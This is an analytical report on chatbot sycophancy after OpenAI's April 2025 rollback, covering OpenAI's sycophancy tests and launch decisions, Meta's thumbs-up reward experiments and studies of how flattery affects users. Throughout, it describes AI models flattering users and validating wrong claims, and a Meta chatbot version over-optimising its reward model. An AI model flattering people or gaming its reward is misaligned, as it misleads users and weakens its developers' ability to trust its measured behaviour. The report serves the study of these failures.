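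OpenAI kept its promise to build a sycophancy test. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy both offline and in early A/B tests, and GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in both. The A/B measurement matters more because it counted sycophantic replies directly, whereas the trial of HH had measured only whether people liked the replies. These results call for some caution, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5 and didn't say whether the test used a separate scorer. If the test used the same scorer, GPT-5 may have learned partly to get good scores from it, much as HH had learned to please users.

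OpenAI has been less consistent about publishing the results. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2025) gives no sycophancy score, and *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test, because it had promised to use it but had not promised to publish the results. By November 2025, OpenAI had also expanded its regular pre-launch review to include tests for emotional reliance and for users with signs of psychosis or mania. Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what these benchmarks test.

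In 2026, OpenAI extended its offline testing by starting to simulate launches before they happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argued in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations cover too little, are unrepresentative of real use and are recognizable as tests. Their method takes real conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and has the new model write its own version of the next reply. An automatic grader can then count the bad replies. OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, whose real replies it already had. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

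With this method, OpenAI could have used HH to rewrite replies from GG's conversations and then counted the flattering ones, without checking whether users were pleased. Someone would still have had to tell the grader to look for flattery, or search the replies for unfamiliar problems, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The method replays one reply at a time, so it can miss behaviour that builds up over a long conversation.

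Outsiders can't easily check whether bad behaviour now blocks launches, because a company has little reason to publicise a model it held back. Two models OpenAI released give some idea of how it decides. In November 2025, it launched GPT-5.1 Instant although the model was slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version it replaced. OpenAI found this in offline tests and, with low confidence, in early A/B data. The model was still better than the August version, and OpenAI said it would investigate further.

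The August 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol is more troubling. OpenAI tested it with simulated users in long, deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies was 0.901, a statistically significant drop from 0.967 for the previous model. OpenAI released Sol anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online trials. As in April 2025, OpenAI had a reassuring trial on real users and a worrying result from another check. This time the trial measured bad replies rather than users' approval, which is an improvement. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 card that such replies are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the measurements have wide error bars. A trial of that kind could easily miss a modest increase.

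OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. OpenAI introduced them along with other safeguards against GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, so they are poor evidence that a model's flattery could stop its launch.

The record on announcing small updates is mixed. By May 2026, OpenAI was publishing notes on changes as minor as removing teaser phrases like "You'll never believe" from follow-ups. But in June 2025 it announced the withdrawal of a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and the same notes have no entry for its release less than a week earlier. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking before it answered, and accidentally did so for a setting it had meant to leave alone. It described both changes in an entry dated 4 February. OpenAI keeps separate notes for ChatGPT as a product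 and may have mentioned these changes there. Only two entries between the promise and May 2026 have a section on limitations, both from June 2025. In OpenAI's favour, automated monitoring caught the o4-mini problem within a week.

There is less evidence about the alpha phase. The release notes up to May 2026 don't mention one. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model, but these were selected partners rather than volunteers from the public. It is even harder to judge whether OpenAI now gives hands-on testers more weight, because system cards mostly report scores.

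OpenAI kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by November 2025 users could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". There is no similar public evidence that OpenAI gave long-term satisfaction more weight in training. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees and told them that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

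## What later studies and models show about training for approval

The April 2025 incident at one company can't establish the lesson usually drawn from it, that a chatbot will learn to flatter people if its maker trains it on their approval. Two groups at Meta have since published more useful evidence. One tried to train social chatbots on thumbs-up reactions and had problems. The other measured how often people prefer the more agreeable reply and found that they do so less often than the usual lesson implies.

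### Thumbs-up reactions at Meta

Meta's social chatbots play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement, meaning how regularly people chatted and how much they chatted when they did. Between August 2024 and April 2025 they released eight new versions and tested each for a week against the one already in use. Seven of the eight raised engagement.

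In a small study, the model that predicted users' thumbs-up reactions mostly agreed with Meta's main reward model. Nie and colleagues still judged the predictor unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could score higher without writing better replies.

One reason was that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor came to favour pleasantries. Nie and colleagues said this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tended to ignore clarifying questions and reward the final answer, which taught the predictor to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. That preference would be a problem with the "shit on a stick" idea, where the best reply might have been to ask whether the user was serious. Approval rates also differed between activities such as romantic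 role-play and making images, so the predictor could base a reply's score partly on the activity.

Nie and colleagues gave no figures for these biases. Wishing someone good night is also a much milder fault than calling their bad plan genius, so the comparison with ChatGPT is plausible but loose.

Their clearest failure was version 12. Before a release, they used a reward model to score the old and new versions' replies to the same prompts, and counted how often the new version scored higher. Successful versions usually did so 50% to 65% of the time. Version 12 scored higher 70.7% of the time with a reward model trained on public users' conversations, but only 43.7% with one trained on internal testers' conversations. When real users tried it, they chatted 2.9% less, and how regularly they chatted barely changed. Its replies were also full of emojis.

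This is over-optimization in a working product, but weaker evidence about flattery. Nie and colleagues did not say they had trained version 12 directly on thumbs-up reactions, and they blamed overfitting to the conversations used to build the reward model.

They responded by adjusting the training data and the annotators' guidelines, and by aiming to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the ceiling as 70%.) They now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. They kept the thumbs-up predictor for rejection sampling, a less powerful method in which a chatbot writes several replies to a prompt and the team uses the highest-scoring one as an example for fine-tuning. This method can select only from replies that existing models already write, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing a chatbot towards replies that score even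 higher. Versions 13 to 15 increased engagement again.

The ceiling protects Meta against a chatbot that people use less, but a chatbot that flattered people into talking longer could pass. Nie and colleagues tracked traits such as emoji use, preachiness and positive sentiment, but listed no measure of sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. They counted this as an improvement, and it may have been one, but that measure doesn't distinguish kindness from flattery.

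A smaller experiment of theirs suggests that removing the reward for a behavior may not be enough to stop it. They deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might spread in the same way, though they didn't test that.

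### How often people prefer agreement

The strongest challenge to the usual lesson is *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). They pointed out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, and counted agreement as "inappropriate" only when a claim called for correction or doubt.

The researchers examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to the site now called LM Arena, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An automatic grader classified each user's claim as valid or invalid and rated every reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It matched human judgements on about 92% of 398 test examples.

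The gap in the table is the share of choices in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The remaining choices were ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
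| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small. In all three datasets, the gap was wider than average for valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct. The exception is the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where voters clearly leaned towards replies that sided with users who were wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that their results weaken the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. That seems right about people in general, but the results are weaker evidence about ChatGPT because the datasets contain choices between replies, not thumbs ratings, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only pretending to be the user. Chatbot Arena is the closest match because its voters write their own prompts, and it has by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims. That comparison is still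 imperfect because the two replies usually come from different models and can differ in many other ways.

They also didn't train a model on these choices, so they couldn't see what a small preference becomes after thousands of training steps. They got some idea from a separate experiment, in which they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge instead of people. For each of 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, Claude Opus wrote one grading guide emphasising the value and another emphasising its opposite. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but the guide for supportiveness still rewarded replies that "validate their views".

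After ten training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to suppress them. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%), and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. So the effect of a small bias in the scoring can grow with training, and a company can produce sycophancy without asking users for approval. But the effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. Twenty values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

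### What a user profile adds

The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured came from giving models information about the user, not from training. They gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages from invented people, with each message written to elicit agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The correct profile added only 3.87 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated it from the message.

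This result makes ChatGPT's memory a more plausible contributor to the flattery of April 2025, since memory also gives the model facts about the user. But the experiment used synthetic, explicit profiles and matched them to messages that invited agreement. Real memories are less complete, and most questions aren't designed to elicit agreement. The experiment measures how sensitive models are to a profile, but it can't show how much memory changed the April 25 update.

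Without any profile, the models also agreed inappropriately more often when users seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than when they seemed open to it (14.0%). Someone with a business plan should therefore probably say that they want to hear what is wrong with it.

### What flattery does to people

A preference for flattering replies could do harm if those replies affect what people do next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

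In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those given the endorsing chatbot felt more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The other 1,605 participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, and the effects on their judgements were larger.

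Participants in all three experiments rated the flattering replies higher, by roughly 9% to 15%. This is more direct evidence than the public datasets provide that training for approval encourages flattery, because the participants were rating replies about their own conduct. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from disapproval making people feel worse about themselves. They also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right.

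A warm, humanlike tone did not change how much the flattery shifted people's judgements. This suggests that the harm comes from endorsing the user's conduct and that a colder style wouldn't prevent it, which matters for OpenAI's later attempts to make ChatGPT friendlier.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. Students achieved on average 49.29% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.78% with the validating one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

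Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Some noticed nothing, while others noticed differences in formatting or depth of explanation, for example. Several blamed their own prompts. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Their thumbs ratings might therefore not have penalised the flattering chatbot, even though the students didn't like it any better.

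The sample is tiny, the results varied greatly between students, and the researchers had designed the flattering chatbot to go along with mistakes. A separate model with access to the planted errors also identified the student's misunderstandings for the correcting chatbot, so an ordinary honest chatbot would probably have helped less. The students' failure to notice is still worrying, because a user who can't spot the problem won't report it.

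### The reported crises

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had counted almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental-health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

The April 25 update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for these cases as a group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described troubling use throughout the spring and summer, mostly after OpenAI had withdrawn HH and gone back to GG, a version that Altman's complaint about sycophancy also covered. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March and died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so his parents' lawsuit is about earlier versions.

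These numbers also don't measure how many crises ChatGPT caused. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot, and among 800 million weekly users, many will become ill for other reasons. The same limits apply to OpenAI's estimate, made after GPT-5's release, that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The individual conversations are still disturbing, and a chatbot can make a crisis worse even if it didn't cause it.

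### ChatGPT after the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. Its own tests had found GPT-5 less sycophantic, and an outside group largely agreed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, holding 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model, and graded the replies.

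GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on a combined measure of sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice. But GPT-5 still flattered users more than it pushed back, and averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. That average counts strong flattery more heavily than mild flattery, so it doesn't mean nearly every reply was sycophantic. The conversations were also difficult, and someone asking for a recipe would presumably see less sycophancy.

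Kirgis and colleagues also found that such results can quickly go out of date. In August, tests of GPT-5 through the API, the separate connection that software developers use, found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. Tests in October found far more good than bad, even though the model's name had not changed.

Many users disliked GPT-5, though their complaints suggest that not all of them missed being flattered. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots. Around GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst shift for any OpenAI release they studied. Some people grieved for GPT-4o as a lost companion. Others complained that GPT-5 had disrupted their writing or coding routines, or that OpenAI had forced the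 change on them.

OpenAI soon made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. One developer in the thread was already complaining that "Great question!" was appearing where it hadn't before. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that warmth can be separated from agreement. Still, it may be hard to train one without the other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

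In his "Code Orange" message that autumn, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". OpenAI could have pursued its target for daily users by making ChatGPT faster or more useful. But it had good reason to know that flattery could also raise daily use, because daily return was one of the measures on which HH had beaten the other candidates in April. GPT-5.1 followed in November, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that complaints on Reddit partly subsided. They measured users' mood, which can't show whether the new model was more sycophantic.

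Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest of which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Given the same deliberately tempting messages and no user profile, the models had rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some of the Claude models were close to zero, so a company can evidently build a popular chatbot that rarely agrees inappropriately with such messages. The study did not cover GPT-5.6.
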